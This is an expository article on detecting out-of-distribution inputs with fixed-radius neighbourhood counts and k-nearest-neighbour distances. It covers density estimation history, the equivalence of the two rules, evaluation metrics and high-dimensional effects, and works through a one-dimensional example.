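# Fixed-radius and fixed-count neighbourhoods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

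## How distance to the training data measures familiarity

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A detector runs alongside the model and flags inputs that look OOD, so that a person can examine them or the system can act more cautiously.

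One family of detectors compares each new input with nearby training examples. A fixed-radius neighbourhood, or epsilon-ball, contains every training example within a set distance of the input, and the detector counts them. A fixed-count neighbourhood contains the k nearest training examples, however far away they are, and the detector measures their distances from the input. Fixed-count methods are called k-NN, for k nearest neighbours. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed k-NN in 1951 to classify a new example by the labels around it, and a 1966 system by Levinthal for displaying molecular structures searched for all points within a fixed distance.

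Work on unfamiliar inputs appears under several other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) try to bring this work together in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain some abnormal examples. Novelty detection starts from clean examples of one normal class. Open-set recognition withholds some classes of a data set during training and tests whether the model can pick them out afterwards. The methods have much in common, and researchers often use the names interchangeably.

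### Why a classifier needs a separate check

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so if the list holds only "cat" and "dog", an aeroplane gets one of those two labels. The classifier's last layer computes a number for each class, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, ..., f_C into positive shares that add up to one, where class c gets the share e^(f_c) / (e^(f_1) + ... + e^(f_C)). The largest share is the classifier's confidence, which gives some indication of how uncertain the label is. An obvious check would flag every input with low confidence.

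In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this check fails far from the training data. ReLU networks are a very common type whose hidden units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it outward along a straight line, and because the regions are convex and finite in number, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there the gap between the largest logit and the others grows steadily, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The argument fails only for a negligible set of directions, or in a region where two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and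 colleagues think hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so an image cannot be moved outward forever and the theorem does not apply directly to images. Experiments in the same paper suggest that networks can still be highly confident on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise.

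Another response to the theorem is to change the classifier instead of adding a separate detector. Hein and colleagues trained a network to spread its confidence evenly across classes on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Mean confidence on the house numbers fell to 0.263, but it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) instead adds an extra class whose logit is designed to grow faster than the others away from the training data, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from that data.

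A second difficulty, which does not depend on extreme distances, is that confidence measures doubt about which of the known labels is right. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may give low confidence to a blurred photograph of either, which is in-distribution, and high confidence to an aeroplane that happens to have features that separate the two. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested logit-based scores from 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of ID images, these scores on average also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images.

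Distance behaves differently, at least far away. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training point contributes to the logits by an amount that shrinks with its distance from the input. Far from all the training points every contribution fades, the logits level out, and each of the C classes receives a share close to 1/C. The shares stay within ε of 1/C once the distance d_min to the nearest training point satisfies

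d_min² ≥ (1/γ) · log( w / log(1 + Cε) ),

where γ sets how fast the contributions shrink and w is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. A neighbourhood detector applies the same dependence on distance outside the classifier, which can stay as it is.

### From an input to a verdict

Distances between raw inputs are often a poor measure of familiarity, because two photographs can have similar pixels but show quite different things. Detectors for neural networks therefore usually measure distances between embeddings, the vectors a trained network uses to represent its inputs.

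Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) give a typical procedure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They take the output of the network's penultimate layer, just before the logits, and scale it to length 1 to get an embedding. They do this once for all training examples and store the results. For a new input, they compute the embedding and find its distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding. If that distance exceeds a threshold, they classify the input as OOD.

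The distance here is Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squared differences between the coordinates of two vectors u and v. The main alternative is cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. Cosine distance ignores length, so the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are at cosine distance 0 and Euclidean distance 9. For vectors of length 1 the two are tied together by the identity

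‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ),

and they put the training examples in the same order. After normalisation it thus makes no difference to the choice of neighbours which one a detector uses, though a Euclidean radius r has to become r²/2 on the cosine scale.

The stored training points are x_1, ..., x_n, the new input's embedding is x, and the chosen distance is d. The fixed-radius and fixed-count neighbourhoods each give one measurement.

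- The ball count N_r(x) is the number of training points with d(x, x_i) ≤ r. It is a whole number between 0 and n, and a point at exactly distance r counts.
- The k-NN distance r_k(x) is the k-th smallest of the distances d(x, x_1), ..., d(x, x_n). So r_1(x) is the distance to the nearest training point, and k can be at most n.

A high count of training points within the fixed radius indicates that an input x is familiar, as does a short k-NN distance. Both measures reflect density, the number of training points per unit of length, area or volume around x.

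In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a score S(x), where a larger value is stronger evidence that the input is OOD, and flag the input when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The k-NN distance can serve as S(x) directly, while the ball count must be negated. Lowering τ makes the detector miss fewer OOD inputs but raise more false alarms. Sun and colleagues set τ so that a high share of ID data, such as 95%, passes, which requires no OOD examples. Salehi and colleagues trace interest in the subject to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly" from the rest, and the choice of distance and threshold still determines which deviations count as marked.

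### Where distance and distribution part ways

Whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution it came from, but a distance-based detector measures how far the input's embedding is from the training data. It therefore relies on an assumption, which Sun and colleagues state openly, that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the ID data in the embedding space.

Li and colleagues dispute the assumption that OOD inputs have embeddings far from the training data. They argue that training a network to separate some classes does not require it to learn features that would separate them from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used photographs of dogs as OOD inputs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector using Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the training features in each direction, did barely better than chance.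 Changing the shape of the neighbourhood cannot fix this, because a dog whose embedding lies among those of cats has close neighbours whether the radius or the count is fixed. The objection is serious for OOD inputs that resemble a known class, but weaker where the embedding separates OOD inputs from the training data.

Whether an input should count as OOD also depends on the detector's purpose, so distance alone cannot settle it. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes absent from training, from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the labels still apply. For a model trained on handwritten characters, typed ones are a covariate shift, and an operator may prefer that the model read them rather than flag them. Similarly, Cai and colleagues treat an example of a known class from a new source as ID if the purpose is to catch new classes,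 and as OOD if the purpose is to catch new sources.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector makes a false alarm when it flags an ID input and a miss when it accepts an OOD input. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags. Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other, so a test has to either fix the threshold or take all thresholds into account.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that assigns random scores gets about 95%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means ID.

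AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The rule for ties matters for ball counts because all inputs with the same number of training points within the radius get the same score.

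A detector can have a middling AUROC and a very poor FPR95. In one of Cai and colleagues' synthetic tests, the GPN detector had an AUROC of 61.1% but accepted 91.6% of the OOD inputs at the 95% threshold. For comparison, the Mahalanobis detector in the dog experiment had an AUROC of 53.7%. Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are in use, so both can mislead when OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detector raises 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

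Papers differ on which class is positive, so FPR95 can refer to two different quantities. Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Suppose a detector faces 100 inputs of each kind. At the threshold that accepts 95 ID inputs, it also accepts 30 OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is 30% with ID as positive. To catch 95 OOD inputs, it needs a lower threshold, at which it might flag 40 ID inputs. Its FPR95 is then 40% with OOD as positive.

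A paper's stated positive class does not always show how its false positive rate is defined. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. Readers therefore have to check each paper's definition before comparing figures. AUROC is safer to compare. *OpenOOD* (2022), a general benchmark, describes it as the chance that an ID example scores higher than an OOD one, but its scores also run in the opposite direction to distance, so the AUROC is the same.

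### A running example on a line

The two measurements are easiest to compare on data that can be checked by hand. Suppose each embedding is a single number, so the distance between two points is the absolute difference between them, and the n = 1,000 training points fall into two groups.

Group A has 900 points, spaced evenly from 1/900 to 1 in steps of 1/900 (about 0.0011). Group B has 100 points, from 10.0 to 19.9 in steps of 0.1, so A is ninety times as dense. An empty stretch nine units long separates the groups. ID inputs fall within the span of A nine times out of ten and within the span of B otherwise. Any input outside both spans is OOD.

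Four queries cover the cases of interest.

| Query | Position | Should count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Inside A, at the same value as a training point | Familiar |
| 15.05 | Inside B, midway between two training points | Familiar |
| 1.2 | Just outside A, 0.2 beyond its last point | Unfamiliar |
| 5 | In the gap, 4 from the edge of A and 5 from the edge of B | Unfamiliar |

The query at 0.5 is a new input that coincides with a training point, which counts as a neighbour at distance 0. Training points are sparser around the query at 15.05, but that alone does not make it unfamiliar. Group B makes up a tenth of the ID inputs, so a detector that flagged all of group B would have a false-alarm rate of at least 10%.

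The query at 1.2 is the difficult one because it lies just outside the range of the training data, and a model in a real application might still handle such an input correctly. Its distance from the nearest training point is 0.2, which is 180 times the gap between neighbours in A but only twice the gap in B.

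## How the ball count and the neighbour distance are related

The ball count N_r(x) and the k-NN distance r_k(x) can each be used to estimate the density of training data around an input. When their settings are matched, they also classify every input the same way. But they rank inputs differently, especially those far from the training data.

### Two estimates of the same density

Suppose the training points come from a distribution with density f. If a ball around x is small enough for f to be nearly constant inside it, a training point falls in the ball with a probability close to f(x) times the ball's volume. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V_d r^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1: 2 on a line, π in a plane and 4π/3 in ordinary space. The share of training points that actually fall in the ball, N_r(x)/n, estimates the same probability. Setting the two equal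 and dividing by the volume gives

f(x) ≈ N_r(x) / (n V_d r^d).

For a fixed-count neighbourhood, the ball grows until it reaches the k-th nearest training point. It then has radius r_k(x) and holds k of the n points, so

f(x) ≈ k / (n V_d r_k(x)^d).

With a fixed radius, only the numerator varies from input to input. With a fixed count, only the denominator does.

In the running example d = 1 and V_1 = 2, and here we use r = 0.25 and k = 5. The query at 15.05 has six training points within 0.25, from 14.8 to 15.3, so the ball estimate is 6 / (1,000 × 2 × 0.25) = 0.012. Its fifth-nearest point is also 0.25 away, so the k-NN estimate is 5 / (1,000 × 2 × 0.25) = 0.010. The estimates differ because the fifth and sixth neighbours tie at that distance and the k-NN formula includes only five points. For a query at 5, the ball is empty and the ball estimate is 0. The fifth-nearest point is 4.004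 away in group A, so the k-NN estimate is about 0.0006.

| Query | Ball count, r = 0.25 | Density from the count | k-NN distance, k = 5 | Density from the distance | True density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 451 | 0.902 | 0.0022 | 1.125 | 0.9 |
| 15.05 | 6 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 0.092 | 0.204 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.004 | 0.0006 | 0 |

At 0.5, the k-NN estimate is a quarter too high because the interval out to the fifth neighbour contains five points but is four gaps wide. At 1.2, both estimates are too high because their intervals extend into group A.

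A detector rarely needs the density itself. With k fixed, a longer distance r_k(x) always means a lower k-NN density estimate, so the two give the same ranking in reverse. With r fixed, the count N_r(x) ranks inputs in the same order as the ball estimate. The distance is also easier to handle than the density when embeddings have many dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a distance that is 1% longer lowers the density estimate by a factor of about 160.

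### Where the estimates came from

Both neighbourhoods appear in *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force. Fix and Hodges wanted to decide which of two populations an observation came from, given a sample from each and no assumption about the form of either distribution. Their basic idea was to take a small region around the observation, find the proportion of each sample that fell inside it, and divide by the region's size. As the samples grow, the region has to shrink so that the density inside it becomes nearly constant, but slowly enough that the expected number of points inside keeps rising.

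Fix and Hodges saw that this gives little guidance for samples of moderate size. A region that is too small holds too few points for a reliable proportion, and one that is too large averages over places where the density differs. They therefore considered making the region just large enough to hold a chosen number of points. In their final version, they grow a single region until it holds k points from the two samples combined, because growing a separate region for each sample could make two different densities look alike.

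Rosenblatt (1956), in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, worked out how accurate the fixed-radius estimate is on a line. For a smooth density, its average squared error is approximately

f(x) / (2nr) + r⁴ f″(x)² / 36,

where f″(x) measures how sharply the density curves at x. The first term comes from chance variation in the count, and it grows as the radius shrinks. The second comes from averaging the density over the interval, and it grows with the radius. The best radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so it takes 32 times as much data to justify halving it. Rosenblatt also replaced the count with a weighted sum in which nearby points can matter more than distant ones. Emanuel Parzen developed this approach in 1962 and Cacoullos extended it to several dimensions in 1964. The ball count is the special case in which every point inside the radius has the same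 weight.

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, fixed the count instead. In Parzen's method the width depends on the sample size but not on where the observations fall, whereas their neighbourhood adapts to the observations, which they considered a desirable feature. Their proof uses the probability that a new point lands inside the ball reaching to the k-th nearest training point. This probability is itself random, since it depends on the sample. In a preprint of the paper, Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry show that it has mean k/(n+1) and variance

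k(n − k + 1) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)),

whatever the density f may be. They accordingly use k/(n+1) in their estimate where the formula above has k/n, which makes little difference for large n.

With a fixed count of k neighbours, the typical relative error from chance alone is therefore about 1/√k in dense and sparse regions alike, or roughly 45% for k = 5. The relative error of a ball count depends on how many points the ball holds. If the points in the running example were random draws, the count in a ball of radius 0.25 would have a relative error of about 3.5% in the middle of group A and 45% in group B.

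For the k-NN estimate to approach the true density as the sample size n grows, k must increase without limit while k/n falls to zero. Growing k like the square root of n meets both conditions. Moore and Henrichon (1969), in *Uniform Consistency of Some Estimates of a Density Function*, showed that for a density on a line that is uniformly continuous and positive everywhere, the largest error over the whole line also tends to zero.

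Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's theorem covers only points where the density is positive and continuous, which excludes many of the inputs an OOD detector is meant to catch. A simpler argument covers inputs well outside the training distribution. If no training point can fall within distance D of x, then r_k(x) is at least D and the estimate is at most k/(n V_d D^d), which tends to zero as k/n does.

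### When the two rules give the same verdict

A detector based on counts accepts an input when N_r(x) ≥ k, and one based on distances accepts it when r_k(x) ≤ r. These conditions are equivalent:

N_r(x) ≥ k exactly when r_k(x) ≤ r.

We can prove this by sorting the distances from x to the training points from shortest to longest, so that r_k(x) is the k-th in the list. If r_k(x) ≤ r, the first k distances are all at most r, so the ball of radius r contains at least k points. Conversely, if the ball contains at least k points, then at least k distances are at most r. These include the k-th shortest, so r_k(x) ≤ r. The proof holds for any density, number of dimensions or choice of distance.

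Whether the ball includes points exactly at distance r can change the result. For the query at 15.05, the fifth-nearest point is exactly 0.25 away, so both rules accept the query when k = 5 and r = 0.25. A program that counted only points strictly closer than 0.25 would find four and flag the query.

In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) define the neighbour distance r_k(x) as the smallest radius at which a ball around x holds at least k training points, so any guarantee about a cut-off on the neighbour distance carries over to the ball count, and vice versa. They prove that, under a smoothness condition on the density, there is a radius r for which, with high probability, every input of zero density has r_k(x) > r and every input with r_k(x) ≥ r has low density. With the same probability, a detector that flags inputs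 with fewer than k training points within distance r therefore catches every zero-density input and flags only low-density ones.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice, because it requires k to be at least 2⁸ · log(2/δ)² · d · log n, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With natural logarithms and δ = 0.05, the minimum k is about 24,000 for 1,000 points on a line, which is more neighbours than there are points. Bahri and colleagues' experiments use k = 1.

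Several well-known methods are versions of the same rule. In 1980, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed one for detecting abnormal behaviour that places a ball of radius r around every training point and treats anything outside all the balls as abnormal. An input is in a ball exactly when at least one training point lies within r of it, so this is the rule with k = 1, which is the same as a cut-off on the distance to the nearest neighbour. *A fully data-driven method for estimating the shape of a point cloud* (2014) also cites a 1976 paper by Chevalier on estimating the region that a distribution occupies.

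*Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) gives the conditions under which the union of balls converges to that region. The radius must tend to zero, but much more slowly than n^(−1/d), which is roughly the scale of the gaps between neighbouring points. The probability of drawing an ID input in the mismatch between the union and the true region then tends to zero. This probability is the false-alarm rate, because ID inputs never come from outside the true region. As the radius shrinks, an OOD input at any fixed distance from the region eventually falls outside every ball and is detected.

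DBSCAN, a clustering method that Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, applies the rule to the data points themselves. A point is a core point if at least a minimum number of points, including itself, lie within a radius ε. Including the point itself shifts k by one, because each point is its own nearest stored point, at distance 0. DBSCAN is also more lenient than a plain ball count, because a point with too few neighbours still joins a cluster if it lies within ε of a core point. Only the remaining points count as noise. With ε = 0.25 and a minimum of five, a point at 1.25 would have only the training point at 1 within ε, but it would join group A because that training point is a core point.

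In 1998, Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng defined a point as an outlier if at least a fraction p of the data lies farther than a distance D from it. With 1,000 stored points, p = 0.996 and D = 0.25, an input is an outlier when at most four stored points lie within 0.25 of it. This is again the rule with k = 5 and r = 0.25.

The equivalence applies only to the verdict, and the two neighbourhoods can contain different points. At 0.5, the five nearest neighbours all lie within 0.0022, while the ball of radius 0.25 contains 451 points. A method that uses the neighbours' labels can therefore give different answers for the two neighbourhoods. Chen and Shah (2018) accordingly give separate guarantees for k-NN and fixed-radius prediction in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*.

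### What changes when the threshold moves

Changing the threshold changes r in a k-NN distance detector, where k is fixed, and changes k in a ball-count detector, where r is fixed. Their verdicts are guaranteed to match only when both use the same k and r. If an operator picks k and sets r to the distance that accepts 95% of ID inputs, a ball count with that radius and a minimum of k points has the same FPR95. Its AUROC can still differ because the two scores rank inputs differently.

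With k = 1 and r = 0.25 in the running example, both rules accept the query at 1.2 and every input within the span of group B. An operator who wants to flag 1.2 can lower the distance threshold to 0.1. This causes no false alarms, because every input within the span of group B has a training point within 0.05. Raising the minimum count instead would flag all of group B before it flagged 1.2, because the query at 1.2 has 46 points within 0.25 and no input in group B has more than six. A count can flag 1.2 and still accept group B only with a smaller radius, such as r = 0.1 with a minimum of one point, which is the same rule as the lowered distance threshold.

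In 2000, Sridhar Ramaswamy, Rajeev Rastogi and Kyuseok Shim used the fixed-count measurement to rank the points of a data set. They sorted the points by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour and reported a chosen number of those with the largest distances as outliers. The user chooses k and the number of outliers. Knorr and Ng's definition instead requires the user to choose a distance D, which may take trial and error, and it labels each point as an outlier or not without ranking them.

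Bahri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, r_k(x) correctly ranks two inputs by density if their true densities differ by more than a certain margin. The margin contains the term (k/n)^(1/d), which shrinks very slowly as k/n falls when the dimension d is large. With k/n = 0.001, the term is 0.001 in one dimension but 0.987 in 512 dimensions. Training embeddings may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, in which case the ranking could be more reliable than this bound implies.

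Every input with no training point within r has a count of zero, so with r = 0.25 the query at 5 scores the same as one at 500. Their distances to the fifth-nearest point are 4.004 and 480.5. Ties at zero don't affect a rule that flags every empty ball, but they do affect AUROC. Suppose all OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs have empty balls. The other 95% of ID inputs are ranked correctly against every OOD input, and tied pairs count as half, so the AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05/2 = 0.975. Using the distance to the nearest neighbour to break the ties could give an AUROC anywhere from 0.95 to 1, depending on how well that distance separates the tied ID and OOD inputs.

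The ties also limit how permissive the detector can be. The loosest useful threshold accepts any input with at least one point in its ball. If that still causes too many false alarms, the operator has to enlarge the radius, whereas a distance threshold can rise by any amount.

### Density estimates far from the data

The fixed-radius estimate is a proper probability density, as Rosenblatt pointed out, because it is never negative and integrates to one over all space. Each training point adds 1/(n V_d r^d) to the estimate throughout a ball of volume V_d r^d, so each contributes 1/n to the integral and the n points together contribute one.

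The k-NN density estimate has an infinite integral. Far from all the data, the distances to the training points are nearly equal, so at a large distance ρ the estimate is close to k/(n V_d ρ^d). A thin shell at that distance has a volume of d V_d ρ^(d−1) times its thickness, so it contributes about kd/(nρ) per unit of thickness. Integrating this from ρ to 2ρ gives (kd/n) · log 2, so each doubling of the distance adds about the same amount and the integral grows without limit.

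In the running example, each doubling adds about 0.0035, so adding a total of one would take almost 300 doublings. The slow decay is more noticeable in individual estimates. Ten standard deviations from its mean, a normal distribution has a density of about 10^(−22), while a k-NN estimate from 1,000 draws with k = 5 would typically be a few ten-thousandths.

This error doesn't matter for a detector that only ranks inputs by distance, and because the decay is slow, a distant input can still be distinguished from a more distant one. It matters more when a method treats the estimates as probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, estimate a separate k-NN density for each class, with k proportional to the size of the class, and combine them by Bayes' rule into a probability that the input belongs to each class. Very far from all the data, the classes'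 density estimates would become equal, and the class probabilities would match the classes' shares of the training set. This limit never arises in their method because the embeddings have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. They also use the density of the predicted class as a separate score for how atypical an input is.

### How the scores respond when the input moves

Small changes to an input, such as noise in a photograph, move its embedding. Suppose it moves from x to x′, a distance δ. The k nearest training points to x all lie within r_k(x) of x. By the triangle inequality, they lie within r_k(x) + δ of x′, so the k-th nearest point to x′ can be no farther away than that. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives

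|r_k(x′) − r_k(x)| ≤ δ.

The k-NN distance therefore changes by at most the distance the embedding moves. The density estimate computed from it has no such bound, and with k = 1 it grows without limit as the input approaches a training point.

A ball count can jump. At 15.05 two of the six points in the ball lie exactly on its boundary, and moving the query to the right by any amount, however small, drops the one at 14.8 and leaves five. The jump can be much larger if the training data contain duplicates. If 300 identical embeddings lie at distance exactly r, a tiny move can change the count by 300. What does hold, for δ up to r, is

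N_{r−δ}(x) ≤ N_r(x′) ≤ N_{r+δ}(x),

because every training point within r − δ of x is within r of x′, and every point within r of x′ is within r + δ of x. For the query at 1.2 with r = 0.25 and a move of 0.01, the bounds are 37 and 55. A move to 1.21 reaches the lower bound and a move to 1.19 reaches the upper one, from a starting count of 46. The distance to the fifth neighbour changes by only 0.01 in either case.

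For a given k and r, the two rules accept the same inputs, so the smoother score does not make the verdict more stable. The k-NN distance does show how close an input is to a change of verdict, since no move shorter than the gap between r_k(x) and r can alter it. With k = 5 and r = 0.25, that gap is 0.046 at 1.2, 3.75 at 5 and zero at 15.05. These are distances between embeddings, and a network may turn a barely visible change in a photograph into a large move in the embedding space.

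## Why a fixed-radius ball can be empty

A ball with no training points is the strongest evidence of unfamiliarity that a ball count can give. But the ball may be empty either because the input lies outside the region that the training data come from, or because it lies in a part of that region where the training set has few examples.

### The probability of an empty ball

Let P(B) be the probability that one point drawn from the training distribution falls in the ball B. The point misses the ball with probability 1 − P(B). If the n training points are independent draws, the probability that they all miss is

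Pr(N_r(x) = 0) = (1 − P(B))^n ≈ e^(−nP(B)).

The approximation e^(−nP(B)) is good when P(B) is small, and it is never below the true probability that the ball is empty, because 1 − p is at most e^(−p) for every p. Here nP(B) is the expected number of training points in the ball. With one expected point, the ball is empty about 37% of the time, and with three, about 5%.

The training points in the running example are evenly spaced, so the formula does not describe them exactly. It applies if we redraw them at random with the same densities, 0.9 in group A and 0.01 in group B. The table uses a radius of 0.04.

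| Query | Ball count, even spacing | Expected count, random draws | Probability of an empty ball, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 72 | Below 10^(−30) |
| 15.05 | 0 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

### Outside the data or thinly sampled

The queries at 15.05 and 5 both have a count of zero, but only the one at 5 is OOD. They differ in P(B), which a detector does not know. At 15.05, P(B) is 0.0008, so ten times as much training data would cut the probability of an empty ball from 45% to about 0.03%. At 5, P(B) is zero, so the ball stays empty however much data we collect. Enlarging the radius also separates the two queries. With r = 0.1, the query at 15.05 has two neighbours, while the ball around 5 stays empty until r reaches 4.

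Thin sampling causes false alarms. With even spacing and r = 0.04, the middle fifth of every gap in group B is farther than r from any training point, so a rule that flags empty balls flags about 20% of group B and 2% of all ID inputs. With random draws, the gaps are uneven and the rule flags about 4.5% of all ID inputs.

A rule that flags empty balls can also miss OOD inputs, because the balls around the outermost training points extend past the edge of the data. *DBSCAN* (2017), a paper on the clustering method of that name, measures both errors together as the total volume that lies in the union of balls or the true region but not both. In the running example with r = 0.04, the union leaves 1.98 units of group B uncovered and extends 0.16 units beyond the ends of the two groups. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting and with a suitable radius, the union of balls handles thin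 sampling as well as any method can, in the sense that it allows the lowest density inside the region to shrink at the fastest possible rate as the sample grows.

Many distributions have no sharp edge, so the two causes differ only in degree. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so P(B) is never exactly zero. But six standard deviations from the mean, a ball with a radius of 0.04 standard deviations would need about two billion training points to have one expected neighbour. A realistic training set would leave that ball empty, and an operator would probably want the detector to flag an input there.

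### The effect of dimension

Adding dimensions can empty a ball even when the input is well inside the data. Suppose 50,000 training points are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the input is at least 0.1 from every face. A ball of radius 0.1 around the input then fits inside the cube, and the expected number of training points in it is n V_d r^d, where V_d is again the volume of a ball of radius 1.

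| Dimensions | Expected neighbours, r = 0.1 | Probability of an empty ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,570 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 209 | Practically 0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 99.999% |

Each added dimension multiplies r^d by 0.1. The factor V_d does little to offset this, since it peaks at 5.26 in five dimensions and then falls. In ten dimensions, it would take about 3.9 billion training points to get one expected neighbour. The table also overstates the expected count for any input within 0.1 of a face of the cube, because part of the ball lies outside the cube. In ten dimensions, only 11% of the cube is at least 0.1 from every face.

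A larger radius would bring points into the ball, but in high dimensions it has to be very large. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives figures for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The median distance from a random query to its nearest neighbour is 1.97, so a ball of that radius around a random query is empty half the time, even though the radius is almost twice the cube's side. The average distance between two data points is only 2.87.

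### When distances concentrate

The nearest neighbour in the 50-dimensional cube is more than two thirds as far away as an average point. In two dimensions it would be far closer. This narrowing of the range of distances is known as concentration. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives it for two random points with m coordinates whose squared differences are independent and follow the same distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average distance grows roughly as √(mμ), but the standard deviation of the distance stays close to σ/(2√μ). The spread relative to the average is therefore about

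σ / (2μ√m),

which tends to zero as m grows.

If each point has 512 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two points averages 32, with a standard deviation of 1. With 50,000 training points and a new input from the same distribution, a ball of radius 28 around the input is usually empty, and a ball of radius 36 contains nearly all the training points. Only a narrow range of radii gives counts that can distinguish one input from another.

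Kevin Beyer and colleagues found a more general condition in 1999, which Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) restate in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*. The condition is that the variance of the distance from a random query to a random data point, divided by the square of the mean distance, tends to zero as the dimension grows. When it holds, the farthest data point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. More exactly, for every ε > 0, the probability that the largest distance is at most 1 + ε times the smallest tends to one.

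The theorem treats the points as random variables, so, as *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019) points out, it describes distributions and not the geometry of a given set of points. It also keeps the number of points constant while the dimension grows. According to *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009), Hsu and Chen later proved that for a constant number of points the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Lakshman and colleagues cite a similar converse by Durrant and Kabán for sufficiently large data sets. If the ratio does not tend to zero, the nearest and farthest points remain distinguishable.

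Beyer's result compares the nearest point with the farthest. Comparing the nearest point with the average one is more useful for judging the size of an empty ball, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for that case. In *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory*, Pestov (2010) allows the data set to grow too, and proves that the distance to the nearest neighbour approaches the average distance between two points for almost all queries, provided the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially in the dimension. Pestov calls this the "empty space paradox". A radius well below the average distance will then give an empty ball almost everywhere, including in the middle of the training distribution.

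Distances can be useful even when they concentrate. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) summarises one such case, for clustered data. Distances within a cluster may all become nearly equal, but a query can still be matched to its own cluster if distances to another cluster settle at a different value. Distances may also help identify OOD inputs in this way. If we add 0.5 to every coordinate of an input in the 512-dimensional example, its average distance to the training points rises from 32 to about 33.9, nearly two standard deviations, although a shift of 0.5 would be hard to notice in any one coordinate.

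The nearest neighbour can also remain the right one when the contrast between distances disappears. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) analyses points observed with noise, in a model where the expected relative contrast between the closest and farthest points tends to zero. At some growth rates, a point's nearest neighbour in the noisy data is still very likely its true neighbour. The practical difficulty for a fixed-radius detector is setting the radius within the narrow band where the distances lie.

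### Intrinsic dimension

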